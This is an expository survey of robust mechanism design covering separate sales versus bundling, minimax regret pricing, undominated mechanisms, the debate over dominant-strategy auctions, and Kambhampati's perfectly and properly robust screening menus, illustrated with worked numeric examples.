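The same approach applies to bundling, which is very hard for a Bayesian seller. Even with two goods and a known distribution, the best mechanism may need an infinite menu of lotteries. In *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, Carroll (2017) assumes that the seller knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each good but nothing about how those values are correlated. He shows that she should then sell each good separately, as if it were the only one. The result also covers goods that come in several qualities, where the seller offers the ordinary Bayesian menu for each good.

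For example, suppose a buyer values each of two goods at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Selling the goods separately at 1 each earns 2 per buyer. Selling them only as a bundle at 3 earns 2.25 on average if the two values are independent, and 3 if a buyer who values one good at 2 always values the other at 1. But if each buyer values both goods equally, half of buyers value the bundle at 2 and half at 4, so it earns only 1.5 on average. No mechanism earns more than 2 on average in that last case, so 2 is the most the seller can guarantee without knowing how the values are correlated.

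Carroll's intuition is that revenue from separate sales doesn't depend on the correlation. He explains that this is not a proof, because a bundling scheme's revenue could vary with the correlation and still always be higher. To rule this out, he constructs, for any set of goods, a joint distribution under which no mechanism earns more than selling them separately.

Che and Zhong (2022), in *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, argue that Carroll's result in favor of separate sales may not seem so surprising given his assumptions. His seller knows the distribution of values for each good but not how those values are related, so she can predict the revenue from separate sales but not from bundles. Che and Zhong instead assume that she knows only the average value of each good and some measure of how widely values are dispersed. If she knows the dispersion for each good,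 separate sale at independent random prices is still best. If she knows the dispersion of the total value of all the goods, she should sell them only as one bundle, at a random price. If she has this information for groups of goods, she should bundle the goods within each group and sell the groups separately.

In the extreme case where every buyer values two goods at exactly 1 in total, the seller can charge 1 for the pair and collect the full value. To price the goods separately, the seller would have to guess how buyers divide that total between the two goods. Che and Zhong also show that bundles that don't match the seller's information are not optimal.

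Carrasco and colleagues find that when a seller knows only the average value of each good, the averages are equal, and each value lies between 0 and 1, full bundling and separate sale guarantee the same revenue. The seller therefore has no reason to prefer either method. For two goods with averages of 0.5, the guarantee is about 0.373, twice that for one good. Advice about bundling from a worst-case model therefore depends almost entirely on which statistics the modeller assumes the seller knows.

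### Measuring regret instead of revenue

All of these results require some fact about the distribution. A seller who knows only that values lie between 0 and 1 can still get a definite answer if she judges mechanisms by regret instead of worst-case revenue. If the buyer's value is v, her regret is v − R(v), the difference between what she could have earned had she known the value and what she does earn. Under the minimax regret criterion, she chooses the mechanism whose largest regret is smallest.

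If the seller sets a fixed price p, she loses a sale worth almost p when the buyer's value is just below p, and undercharges by 1 − p when the value is 1. A price of 0.5 minimizes her worst-case regret, which is then 0.5.

A random price does better. Let r be the largest regret she will accept. She can sell nothing to buyers with values below r, because her regret is then less than r. For higher values she needs v − R(v) = r, so R must have a slope of 1. That slope is v × q′(v), as before, so q′(v) = 1/v and q(v) = ln(v/r). The probability reaches 1 at v = 1 only if r = 1/e, or about 0.368. She therefore draws a price between 0.368 and 1 with density 1/p, and her regret is never more than 0.368.

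An equal-revenue distribution again shows that she can't improve on this. If the share of buyers with a value of at least p is 1/(ep), for p between 1/e and 1, the average value is 2/e and every mechanism earns at most 1/e. The average regret is then at least 1/e, so the largest regret is too. Bergemann and Schlag solved this problem in 2008, and *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) recovers their result as the one-bidder case of an auction.

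Minimising regret is closely related to ordinary profit maximisation. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) notes that, for a regulator who faces a monopolist and has a prior over the unknowns, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising the expected payoff. This is because the expected full-information payoff doesn't depend on the regulator's policy. The two criteria differ only when the decision maker looks at the worst case.

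A third criterion is the share of the buyer's value that the seller collects. She can guarantee a positive share only if values have a positive minimum. With values between 1 and 3, the seller wants R(v) = sv for the highest possible s. She charges 1 with probability s and spreads the remaining probability over higher prices p, up to 3, with density s/p. The probabilities add up to one when s(1 + ln 3) = 1, so s is about 0.48. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) compares the three criteria for values from 1 up to some maximum. The table gives the results for a maximum of 3.

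| What the seller protects | Price | Lowest revenue | Largest regret | Lowest share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Regret | Random, from 1.10 to 3 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Share of value | 1 with probability 0.48, otherwise random up to 3 | 0.48 | 1.57 | 0.48 |

Pavan says that regret and share-of-surplus criteria give sharper predictions than worst-case revenue, but for one good with a minimum value of 1, worst-case revenue already gives the sharpest possible prediction, a price of 1. The other two criteria also take high values into account. A seller who charges 1 loses revenue if the buyer would have paid 3, and the regret criterion counts that loss against her. Under these two criteria, she therefore sometimes refuses to sell to a buyer with a value of 1.

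The usual objection to regret is that it can depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the buyer's value is either 0.4 or 1, and the seller chooses between a price of 0.4 and a price of 1. The low price has a regret of 0.6 if the value is 1, and the high price has a regret of 0.4 if the value is 0.4, so she charges 1. Now suppose that, instead of selling, she could take a bet that pays her 0.9 if the value is 0.4 and costs her 1 if it is 1. She would never take the bet, because its largest regret is 2. But the most she could earn when the value is 0.4 is now 0.9, so the largest regret from charging 1 rises to 0.9, while the largest regret from charging 0.4 is still 0.6. She therefore switches to the low price because of a bet she rejects. Ranking options by worst-case revenue can't produce this reversal, because an option's worst-case revenue doesn't depend on which other options are available.

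One reply is that the problem doesn't arise within the pricing model, where the benchmark is the buyer's value. No buyer pays more than that on average, so adding a pricing rule can't raise the benchmark or change the regret from the existing rules. Only an opportunity from outside the model, like the side bet, can do that.

Defenders of regret also point out that the worst-case rule gives up a different principle, that mixing every alternative with the same option should not change the ranking. Minimax regret satisfies this principle whether or not the added option is risky, because the mixture shrinks every regret in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms guarantee it only when the added option is a sure payoff. A risky option can change a worst-case ranking because it may offset the bad outcomes of one alternative and not those of another.

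## Why should a seller avoid a dominated mechanism?

A seller can discard some mechanisms without knowing anything about the distribution of buyer types. One menu weakly dominates another if it earns at least as much from every type and more from at least one. Under any distribution, the dominated menu earns no more than the other, and it earns less whenever a type on which the two differ has positive probability. A mechanism is admissible, or undominated, if no other mechanism weakly dominates it. The principle of avoiding dominated choices is much older than robust mechanism design. Kambhampati traces it to work by Kenneth Arrow in 1951 and by Luce and Raiffa in 1957.

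A mechanism with the highest guarantee can fail this test, as three menus from the three-type example show.

| Menu | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 | Profit from type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities 1, 2, 3 at prices 1, 3, 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Quality 1 only, at price 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qualities 0, 1, 3 at prices 0, 2, 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first two menus both guarantee 0.5, so they are equal under the maxmin criterion, but the first dominates the second. The third menu guarantees nothing, yet no menu dominates it, for a reason involving priors that is explained below. So a mechanism can be maxmin optimal even if it is dominated, and being undominated does not make it maxmin optimal.

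A seller who ranks mechanisms by their guarantees loses nothing by giving up a dominated one, because if it has the highest guarantee, so does the mechanism that dominates it.

### The two-type case

With two types, only one robust menu is admissible. When the types are 1 and 2, all robust menus make type 1 the same offer, so they can differ only in what they earn from type 2.

Type 2 pays at most 2q − 1 for quality q, since it could buy the basic product instead, so the seller's profit from type 2 is at most

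2q − 1 − q²/2 = 1 − (q − 2)²/2.

This is largest at q = 2, where the price is 3 and the profit is 1. Any other quality earns less, and so does quality 2 at a lower price. A lottery over qualities does no better, because the same bound holds with the average of (q − 2)² in place of (q − 2)². The efficient and maximal menu, with qualities 1 and 2 at prices 1 and 3, is thus the only robust menu that earns 1 from type 2, and it dominates every other robust menu. Kambhampati shows that the same holds for any two types that satisfy the model's assumptions.

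With three types, two profits remain to compare once type 1's offer is fixed. Compared with the efficient menu, the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 earns 0.5 less from type 2 and 1 more from type 3, so neither menu dominates the other.

### A defence of dominant-strategy auctions, and a reply

Admissibility came into robust mechanism design through a dispute about auctions. In a dominant-strategy auction, honest reporting is best for each bidder whatever the other bidders do. The best-known example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The name refers to the bidders' strategies, not to whether the auction dominates other auctions. Economists often recommend dominant-strategy auctions because the seller doesn't need to know what the bidders believe about one another.

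Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, asked whether this recommendation follows from any principle. It isn't obvious that it does, because a seller who is unsure what bidders believe could ask them and use the answers in a more complicated auction. They defend the simple auction on the grounds that it guarantees the seller the highest expected revenue. In their model, she trusts her estimate of how the bidders' values are distributed, perhaps from past auctions, but allows for any beliefs that bidders might hold about one another.

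The working paper of the same title, by Chung and Ely (2004), contains an example with two bidders. The values have these probabilities:

| | Bidder 1's value is 4 | Bidder 1's value is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2's value is 11 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bidder 2's value is 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best dominant-strategy auction offers the object to bidder 2 for 11 and, if bidder 2 declines, to bidder 1 for 9. It earns 7.1 on average and leaves the object unsold when the values are 4 and 5.

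Suppose first that the bidders' beliefs match the table. If bidder 2's value is 5, he thinks bidder 1 is equally likely to have either value. If it is 11, he thinks bidder 1's value is 4 with probability 3/4. The seller can now sell to bidder 2 for 5 when bidder 1's value is 4, as long as she requires a bidder 2 who reports 5 to take a bet. He pays her 9 if bidder 1's value is 4 and receives 9 if it is 9. A bidder with value 5 expects to break even on the bet. A bidder with value 11 who reported 5 would save 6 on the price with probability 3/4, an expected gain of 4.5, but would expect to lose 4.5 on the bet, so he gains nothing by lying. The seller's average revenue rises to 8.6, which is the whole surplus.

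Chung and Ely then construct beliefs that make such bets useless. Each bidder believes what the seller would believe about the rival if she knew only that the bidder's value was at least its actual level. If bidder 2's value is 11, the highest possible, this is the same as knowing the value exactly. If it is 5, the lowest possible, "at least 5" gives no information, so bidder 2 thinks that bidder 1's value is 9 with probability 0.4. The seller would put that probability at 0.5 if she knew that bidder 2's value was exactly 5.

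The bet now has to be more generous to be fair to the bidder with value 5 and still cost the bidder with value 11 the necessary 4.5. Bidder 2 would pay 12 if bidder 1's value is 4 and receive 18 if it is 9. The seller thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, so she expects to lose 3 on the bet whenever bidder 2's value is 5. The extra sale brings in 5 half of the time, or 2.5 on average, which doesn't cover the loss. No other bet that meets both conditions would cost her less. The belief of the bidder with value 5 is a weighted average of the seller's belief and that of the bidder with value 11, so a bet that is acceptable to the bidder with value 5 and bad for the one with value 11 must be bad for the seller.

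Under these beliefs no mechanism earns more than 7.1, so no mechanism can guarantee more. The dominant-strategy auction earns 7.1 whatever the bidders believe, because its revenue depends only on their values. It therefore has the highest guarantee.

Chung and Ely prove this for any number of bidders when the value distribution is "regular". Under this condition, if the seller always sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, a bidder who wins at one value also wins at any higher value. They also give a non-regular example in which a dominant-strategy auction is not the seller's best choice under any belief she could hold about the bidders' beliefs. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends the defence beyond the sale of a single object, and *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2017) extends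 it to some auctions in which a bidder's value depends on what other bidders know.

In 2017 Tilman Börgers replied that, in Chung and Ely's setting, for every dominant-strategy auction there is another mechanism that dominates it. *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) summarises his argument as relying on side bets between bidders whose beliefs do not come from a common prior.

A seller who runs a dominant-strategy auction with three bidders can first invite bidders 1 and 2 to bet with each other on bidder 3's value, and charge a small fee if they do. Bidder 3 still has every reason to report honestly, and bidders 1 and 2 can't affect the bet's result through their own reports. Suppose bidder 1 is 80% sure that bidder 3's value is high, bidder 2 is 80% sure that it is low, and each knows that the other disagrees but keeps their own belief. If each stakes 10, both expect to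 gain 6 before the fee, so both accept and the seller collects the fee. If the bidders don't disagree in this way, nobody bets and the auction runs as before. The seller never earns less than in the original auction, and for some beliefs she earns more.

Both results are correct. Under Chung and Ely's worst-case beliefs, the auction earns the same with or without side bets, so side bets don't raise the guarantee. In their two-bidder example, these beliefs are consistent with a single prior that the bidders share and the seller doesn't, so the bidders have no reason to bet with each other. Chung and Ely's argument depends on the bidders' beliefs differing from the seller's, because if they matched, the seller could take the whole surplus in the example. Börgers's argument depends on some bidders' beliefs differing from one another's. The seller in the model considers all beliefs possible,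 so she can't rule out disagreement among bidders. She may have good reasons to keep the simple auction, such as not wanting to run a betting market, but it doesn't give her higher worst-case revenue.

According to Kambhampati, Börgers sees admissibility as a minimal requirement for calling a mechanism robust. Börgers's objection doesn't apply when a seller has only one buyer, because that buyer has no other buyer to bet with. It also doesn't apply to Kambhampati's auction results, which compare dominant-strategy mechanisms only with one another.

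### Admissible mechanisms and priors

A mechanism is admissible if it is optimal for a prior that gives every type positive probability. If another mechanism dominated it, that mechanism would earn at least as much from every type and more from at least one, so its expected profit would be higher. For example, no menu dominates the one with qualities 0, 1 and 3, because it is optimal when the three types are equally likely. A mechanism that is optimal for a prior that rules out some types may be dominated. If all buyers are of type 1, selling only quality 1 at a price of 1 is optimal, but the efficient menu dominates it.

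Conversely, when the seller chooses from finitely many mechanisms and lotteries over them, every admissible mechanism is optimal for some prior that gives every type positive probability. Kambhampati takes this result from a 1954 book by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. In *Dominance and Optimality* (2023), Cheng and Börgers prove a general version that also covers choices between experiments and between monetary gambles.

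A lottery over several options can dominate another option even when none of them does so alone. Suppose option A pays 3 in one state and 0 in the other, option B pays 0 in the first and 3 in the second, and option C pays 1 in both. Neither A nor B dominates C, but choosing between them by a coin toss does, because it pays 1.5 on average in each state. C is therefore not optimal for any belief about the states.

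The proof represents each mechanism as a point whose coordinates are its profits from each type. The lotteries fill in a shape with flat sides, and an admissible mechanism lies on a part of the boundary where raising one profit means lowering another. The mechanism is optimal for some prior if the whole shape lies on one side of a straight line through its point (or a plane, with three types). The slope of the line gives the relative probabilities of the types. Because the sides are flat, every admissible mechanism has such a line that gives each type a positive probability.

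With infinitely many mechanisms, the boundary can curve, and the only line that touches it at an admissible mechanism may give some type zero weight. Kambhampati cites an example from the 2026 version of Cheng and Börgers's paper, and the two-type seller is another. The efficient menu earns 0.5 from type 1 and 1 from type 2, and it is admissible because any menu that earns 0.5 from type 1 earns at most 1 from type 2. But as Mussa and Rosen showed, whenever type 2 has positive probability, some small cut to type 1's quality raises expected profit, so no prior that gives both types positive probability makes the efficient menu optimal. Kambhampati's perfectly robust mechanisms are always maxmin optimal and admissible, but for a similar reason he proves the converse only for finite sets of mechanisms.

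### What admissibility selects on its own

A seller could also drop the worst-case test and require only that the mechanism be undominated. With a single buyer and a single object, this rules out very little. Börgers and colleagues study a buyer whose value lies anywhere between a positive minimum and 1, and show that a mechanism is undominated exactly when it amounts to posting a price, fixed or random, within that range. The dominated mechanisms are those that leave some surplus to the lowest type or don't sell to the highest type for certain.

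Fixed prices are undominated, as the earlier example of a buyer with value 1, 2 or 3 illustrates. A mechanism that dominated a price of 2 would have to collect at least 2 from type 2, so type 2 would get the object for certain and keep no surplus. Type 3 could then get the object for 2 by reporting type 2, so it would pay at most 2. Type 1 would pay nothing, because it would only pay for some chance of getting the object, and type 2 could then gain by reporting type 1. The mechanism would therefore earn no more from any type than the price of 2 does, so it could not dominate that price. By the same reasoning, a price of 3 is undominated, even though it might sell to nobody. The random prices that minimise regret, or that protect the seller's share of the value, are also undominated.

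The test has more effect with several bidders. Börgers and colleagues show that a second-price auction with a fixed reserve price is undominated, but one with a random reserve price is always dominated. In their setting, an auctioneer knows that each of two bidders' values is spread evenly between 0 and 1 but not how the values are correlated. He and Li had found that the highest guarantee among standard dominant-strategy auctions comes from a reserve price drawn evenly between 0 and 0.75. Suppose both bidders have value 0.3. The auction sells at a price of 0.3 if the reserve is below 0.3, which happens with probability 0.4, so it earns 0.12 on average. If the auctioneer instead gave each bidder a 0.4 chance of winning when they tie exactly, at the same price, she would earn 0.24 on average. No bidder would have a new reason to misreport, because a bidder with a slightly higher value already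 has at least a 0.4 chance of winning against a rival at 0.3.

This improvement matters only when exact ties can happen. If the two bidders' values are independent, ties have probability zero and the two auctions earn the same. If the values are always equal, which the auctioneer can't rule out, average revenue rises from about 0.41 to 0.48. Börgers and colleagues also consider strong dominance, a stricter notion that requires an improvement on more than a negligible set of values. They acknowledge that the set of undominated mechanisms is rather large.

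Admissibility is more informative about regulation. In Mishra and Patil (2025), *Undominated monopoly regulation*, a regulator decides whether a monopolist may operate, how much it must produce and what subsidy it receives. The regulator knows the demand and the fixed cost, but only the range of possible marginal costs. She cares about consumer surplus and gives the monopolist's profit a smaller weight, so she is worse off when a low-cost firm collects rent by threatening to report a high cost.

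Mishra and Patil show that in every undominated mechanism, the firm produces at least a minimum quantity whenever it operates. The firm's rent depends only on the probability that it operates multiplied by the quantity it then produces. Suppose that consumers will pay 10 − q for the marginal unit at quantity q, and that the fixed cost is 0.5. Producing 1 unit half of the time then gives the firm the same rent as always producing 0.5 units. It lowers consumers' average value from 4.875 to 4.75 but saves 0.25 in average fixed costs. The minimum quantity in this example is 1.

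Mishra and Patil also find that an undominated mechanism never requires more than the efficient quantity, and that the efficient mechanism is dominated. The second result differs from the two-type example, where the efficient menu is admissible, because they allow marginal cost to take any value in an interval.

The efficient menu has the same problem if buyer types can lie anywhere between 1 and 3, because the seller then earns 0.5 from every type. If the seller instead offers type θ the quality (θ + 1)/2, at the highest prices that incentive compatibility allows, type 1 still gets quality 1 and every other type gets less than the efficient quality. The surplus from type θ falls by (θ − 1)²/8, but the buyer's rent falls by (θ − 1)²/4, so the seller earns more from every type except the lowest.

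This improvement is impossible with a finite list of types. Any change to type 1's offer lowers the profit from type 1. If that offer stays the same, type 2's rent can't fall, so any change to type 2's quality lowers the profit from type 2. The same argument applies to each higher type in turn. The efficient menu is therefore admissible for any finite list of types, however closely spaced, but dominated when the types fill an interval.

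## What does perfect robustness require, and what does it still allow?

The efficient menu is robust and admissible, but no single prior would lead the seller to choose it over every alternative. To justify it, she needs beliefs that put type 1 first and count types 2 and 3 only when comparing menus that earn her the same profit from type 1.

### Ranking options with a list of beliefs

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) developed a theory of such beliefs in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*. A lexicographic probability system, or LPS, is an ordered list of probability distributions. The decision maker compares two options by their expected payoffs under the first distribution. If these are equal, she compares them under the second, and so on down the list.

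Their example compares two bets on a die that might land on an edge. The first belief gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges a probability of 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. The other pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If v is above 1, the first bet has the higher expected payoff under the first belief, and the edges don't matter. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first belief, and the second belief breaks the tie in favor of the bet that includes the edges. So there is no v at which the two bets are equally attractive. Someone who gave the edges an ordinary probability of 0.1% in total would be indifferent at a v of about 1.006.

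The Archimedean axiom of ordinary expected utility theory excludes such preferences. If a person prefers x to y and y to z, the axiom requires that they still prefer x to y when x is mixed with a small enough chance of z. Blume and colleagues require this only when the three options differ in a single state of the world. They show that preferences satisfying this weaker axiom and the other standard ones correspond to a utility function and an LPS with no more beliefs than there are states.

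They wanted a theory that excludes dominated choices but still allows a person to treat some events as negligible. If she holds a single belief that rules out some states, she may choose a dominated option. Giving every state a positive probability prevents this, but then she has to trade off gains in each state against gains in every other.

In the next table, each belief in the list puts probability one on a single type, so the seller compares her profits type by type, in the order given.

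| Qualities | Profits in the order type 1, type 2, type 3 | Profits in the order type 1, type 3, type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1.5, 3.5 | 0, 3.5, 1.5 |

The last menu earns nothing from type 1, so it loses under both lists however much it earns from types 2 and 3. The other two menus tie under the first belief. The efficient menu wins if type 2 comes next, and the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 wins if type 3 comes next.

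### The definition

Kambhampati places two conditions on the seller's list of beliefs. The list is adversarial with respect to a mechanism if its first belief puts positive probability only on types that give that mechanism its lowest revenue. The list has full support if every type has positive probability under at least one of its beliefs. A mechanism is perfectly robust if it is optimal for some list that meets both conditions. Without the full-support condition, the definition gives the robust mechanisms, which are the maxmin optimal ones.

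In the three-type example, the first belief must be the worst-case distribution, in which every buyer has type 1. The conditions do not restrict the order of the remaining types, and a later belief may spread its probability over several of them.

Full support is enough to eliminate the menu that sells only quality 1 at a price of 1. This menu earns the same as the efficient menu from type 1, but less from types 2 and 3, and full support requires the list to include a belief that gives type 2 or type 3 positive probability.

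### Trembling hands

The name "perfect" comes from trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, but it may be a poor choice if the other player makes a mistake. Selten's concept requires each strategy to also be a best reply when opponents take every possible action with at least a tiny probability. In the seller's game against Nature, Nature's strategy is to send only buyers of type 1, so a mistake is a buyer of another type. Selling only quality 1 is a best reply only if Nature never makes such a mistake.

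Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, showed that in finite games a lexicographic probability system (LPS) can replace these trembles. A pair of strategies is a perfect equilibrium exactly when each strategy is optimal for some full-support LPS whose first belief matches the opponent's strategy. Perfect robustness places the same requirement on the seller.

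A perfect equilibrium would also require Nature's distribution to be a best reply to a seller who might make mistakes, but perfect robustness does not. Kambhampati drops this condition because Nature is an artificial player, there only to help explain the seller's attitude to uncertainty. As a result, Kambhampati cautions, a perfectly robust mechanism is not automatically part of a perfect equilibrium.

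With finitely many mechanisms, however, the missing condition makes no difference. Blume and colleagues recall that a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect exactly when neither strategy is dominated. Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium, so Nature has at least one undominated worst-case distribution. In a zero-sum game, any mechanism with the highest guarantee forms an equilibrium with any worst-case distribution. An undominated mechanism with the highest guarantee therefore forms a perfect equilibrium with any undominated worst-case distribution.

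### Perfect robustness and admissibility

Kambhampati proves (Proposition 3) that every perfectly robust mechanism is maxmin optimal and admissible, and that the converse holds if the set of mechanisms is finite.

A perfectly robust mechanism is optimal for an adversarial lexicographic probability system, which is an ordered list of beliefs, so it is robust and has the highest guarantee. It is also undominated. If another mechanism dominated it, that mechanism would earn at least as much under every belief in the list. Because the list covers every type, some belief would give positive probability to a type from which the other mechanism earns more. The other mechanism would then rank higher in the lexicographic comparison because of the first such belief, so the original mechanism could not have been optimal.

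For the converse, suppose a mechanism is maxmin optimal and admissible among a finite set of mechanisms and the lotteries over them. It is a best reply to some distribution ν on its worst-case types. Because it is admissible, a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick implies that it is also a best reply to some prior ρ that gives every type a positive probability. It is therefore optimal for the list of beliefs (ν, ρ), which is adversarial and has full support.

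The April 2025 version of Kambhampati's paper claimed this equivalence for the whole screening model, in which the seller has infinitely many menus to choose from. It used the same two-belief list and argued that a suitable ρ exists even then. But no such ρ exists for the efficient menu, because a seller who gives every type some probability always gains by cutting type 1's quality slightly. Removing type 1 from the second belief doesn't help, because a seller who gives both type 2 and type 3 some probability has a reason to cut type 2's quality. The efficient menu needs three beliefs: certainty of type 1, then of type 2, then of type 3. The October 2026 version claims the converse only for finite sets, and shows that particular menus are perfectly robust by constructing a list for each.

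The 2025 claim can still be proved with a longer list, using a theorem from welfare economics. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) study Pareto optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If each person is replaced by a buyer type, and each person's utility by the seller's profit from that type, these outcomes are the admissible mechanisms. Che and colleagues assume that the set of attainable outcomes is convex and closed, meaning that it contains all averages and limits of its members. They prove that every Pareto optimal outcome maximises a weighted sum of utilities, then a second weighted sum among the outcomes tied for the first, and so on for a finite number of rounds. No weight is negative, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight.

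For a menu that is maxmin optimal and admissible, the first belief can be a worst-case distribution. The menus that tie for best under this belief again have a convex and closed set of profits, and none of them dominates the chosen menu. By the theorem, the list can then be completed so that its last belief covers every type. In the 2025 model, where qualities and prices are bounded, the set of attainable profits meets the theorem's condition, so robustness and admissibility together imply perfect robustness.

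### Efficiency at the top and the bottom

With two types, perfect robustness selects only the efficient and maximal menu. That menu dominates every other robust menu and is optimal for the list with type 1 first and type 2 second. With more than two types, Kambhampati proves (Proposition 6) that any perfectly robust menu without lotteries gives the lowest and highest types their efficient qualities and charges the highest prices that its qualities allow.

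The proof shows that a menu lacking any of these features is either not robust or dominated. The lowest type's quality must be efficient because it is efficient in every robust menu. If the seller could raise prices without changing what anyone buys, the menu with the higher prices would dominate.

Suppose the top quality is inefficient, as in a menu with qualities 1, 2 and 2.5. Type 3 pays 4.5 and yields a profit of 1.375. Raising the top quality to 3 at a price of 6 increases this profit to 1.5, and types 1 and 2 still buy what they bought before. There is no higher type who could collect extra rent from the improvement. If some middle types had a quality above the top type's efficient one, the seller could lower theirs to that level as well without reducing her profit from any type.

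Perfect robustness restores the Bayesian rule of no distortion at the top, which the maxmin criterion does not require. For example, the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 5 is robust but not perfectly robust. Excluding lotteries doesn't matter in this example, because offering a lottery's average quality instead always costs less.

Perfect robustness also narrows the choice when the highest guarantee is zero. In the earlier example of an object that costs 1.5 to make and that buyers value at 1, 2 or 3, every price of 1.5 or more is maxmin optimal, but only prices of 2 and 3, and random choices between them, are perfectly robust. A price of 2 earns 0.5 from each of types 2 and 3, while a price of 3 earns 1.5 from type 3 alone. If the second belief covers only these two types, a price of 2 is better when type 2 is more than twice as likely as type 3.

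### What remains open for the middle type

In the quality example, Proposition 6 leaves only the middle quality to choose. Call it q. The highest prices for qualities 1, q and 3 are 1, 2q − 1 and 8 − q, and the seller's profits are

- 0.5 from type 1,
- 2q − 1 − q²/2 from type 2,
- 3.5 − q from type 3.

Profit from type 2 is highest when the middle quality, q, is at its efficient level of 2, and is the same at equal distances above and below 2. Profit from type 3 falls steadily as q rises, because type 3's rent is 1 + q. So any q above 2 is dominated. For example, q = 2.5 and q = 1.5 both earn 0.875 from type 2, but q = 2.5 earns 1 from type 3 and q = 1.5 earns 2.

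Every q from 1 to 2 is perfectly robust. Let the first belief be that all buyers are of type 1, and let the second give type 2 a probability of w and type 3 a probability of 1 − w. The first belief fixes type 1's offer. The seller then chooses q to maximise

w(2q − 1 − q²/2) + (1 − w)(3.5 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 2 − (1 − w)/w. This is the Bayesian formula for type 2's quality, with the inverse hazard rate calculated from the second belief. Solving for w gives w = 1/(3 − q), so each q between 1 and 2 has a second belief that supports it. At q = 2, w = 1 and the second belief covers only type 2, so the list needs a third belief, for type 3.

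| Middle quality | Prices | Profits from types 1, 2, 3 | Probability of type 2 in the second belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 7 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 or less |
| 1.5 | 1, 2, 6.5 | 0.5, 0.875, 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1, with type 3 in a third belief |
| 2.5 | 1, 4, 5.5 | 0.5, 0.875, 1 | none, because the menu is dominated |

Kambhampati uses the menu in the first row to show how much inefficiency perfect robustness allows. Type 2, the middle type, gets the basic product, which is the lowest quality it can get because quality can't fall as the type rises. Trade with type 2 creates a surplus of 1.5 instead of the efficient 2.

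Kambhampati supports this menu with the list type 1, type 3, type 2. The seller first maximizes profit as if she were certain the buyer is type 1, so she offers the basic product at quality 1 and a price of 1. Among the menus that remain, she then does the same for type 3. Her profit from type 3 is at most 4.5 minus a rent of 1 + q, where q is type 2's average quality, so she sets q to its lowest possible value, 1, and sells type 3 quality 3 at a price of 7. These two steps leave type 2 with an average quality of 1 and a price of 1. A lottery with that average would cost more to produce, so she offers quality 1 for certain. No other menu is optimal for this list.

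Selten's trembles give the same result. Giving type 1 a probability of 0.9, type 3 a probability of 0.09 and type 2 a probability of 0.01 turns the list into an ordinary prior. The Bayesian optimal menu then has qualities 0.80, 0.80 and 3 for types 1, 2 and 3. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, the qualities are 0.98, 0.98 and 3. They approach 1, 1 and 3 as the trembles shrink, but the limiting menu is not optimal for any of these priors. If the seller had only finitely many menus to choose from, the limiting menu would be optimal once the trembles were small enough.

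The distortion can be much larger with more types. Suppose there are five types, 1 to 5, and the list begins with type 1 and then type 5. The seller's profit from type 5 is 12.5 minus the sum of the four lower qualities. None of these qualities can be below 1, so she sets them all to 1 and earns 8.5 from type 5, compared with 2.5 under the efficient menu. Types 2, 3 and 4 all get the basic product, and the surplus from trading with them falls by 0.5, 2 and 4.5. The distortion is always downward in this model. If a type's quality were above its efficient level, the seller could lower it to that level, along with any lower type's quality that exceeds that level. This would raise her profit from the types involved and reduce the rent of every type above them.

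The belief lists behind these menus are odd for a cautious seller. She puts her least profitable buyer first, but then treats her most profitable buyer as infinitely more likely than those in between. The adversarial condition allows this because it restricts only the first belief. Proper robustness extends the condition to the later beliefs.

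## Why does proper robustness select the efficient rule for a single buyer?

The beliefs behind the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 reflect caution about the worst case but not about the second worst. Kambhampati illustrates this criticism with a small example in the 2025 version of the paper. A decision maker chooses one of three options, U, M or D, without knowing which of three states, L, C or R, will occur. The table shows the payoff from each option in each state.

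| State | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 6 | 5 |

No option dominates another. U and D both guarantee 1, while M guarantees 0, so a cautious person rejects M even though it yields 6 in two of the three states. If L does not occur, U guarantees 3 and D guarantees only 2. Kambhampati argues that someone who rejects M for the sake of a guarantee should also prefer U to D.

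The same comparison applies to the seller's menus. The efficient menu and the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 earn the same from type 1. If the buyer is not type 1, the efficient menu earns at least 1, but the other menu might earn only 0.5.

### Ordering the types by profit

Kambhampati turns the complaint into a condition on the seller's lexicographic probability system, her ordered list of beliefs. One type is "infinitely more likely" than another if it first gets positive probability in an earlier belief than the other does. The list is strongly adversarial with respect to a menu if a type that is less profitable for the seller under that menu is always infinitely more likely than a more profitable one. Types that give equal profits can therefore come in any order, but types that first appear in the same belief must give equal profits.

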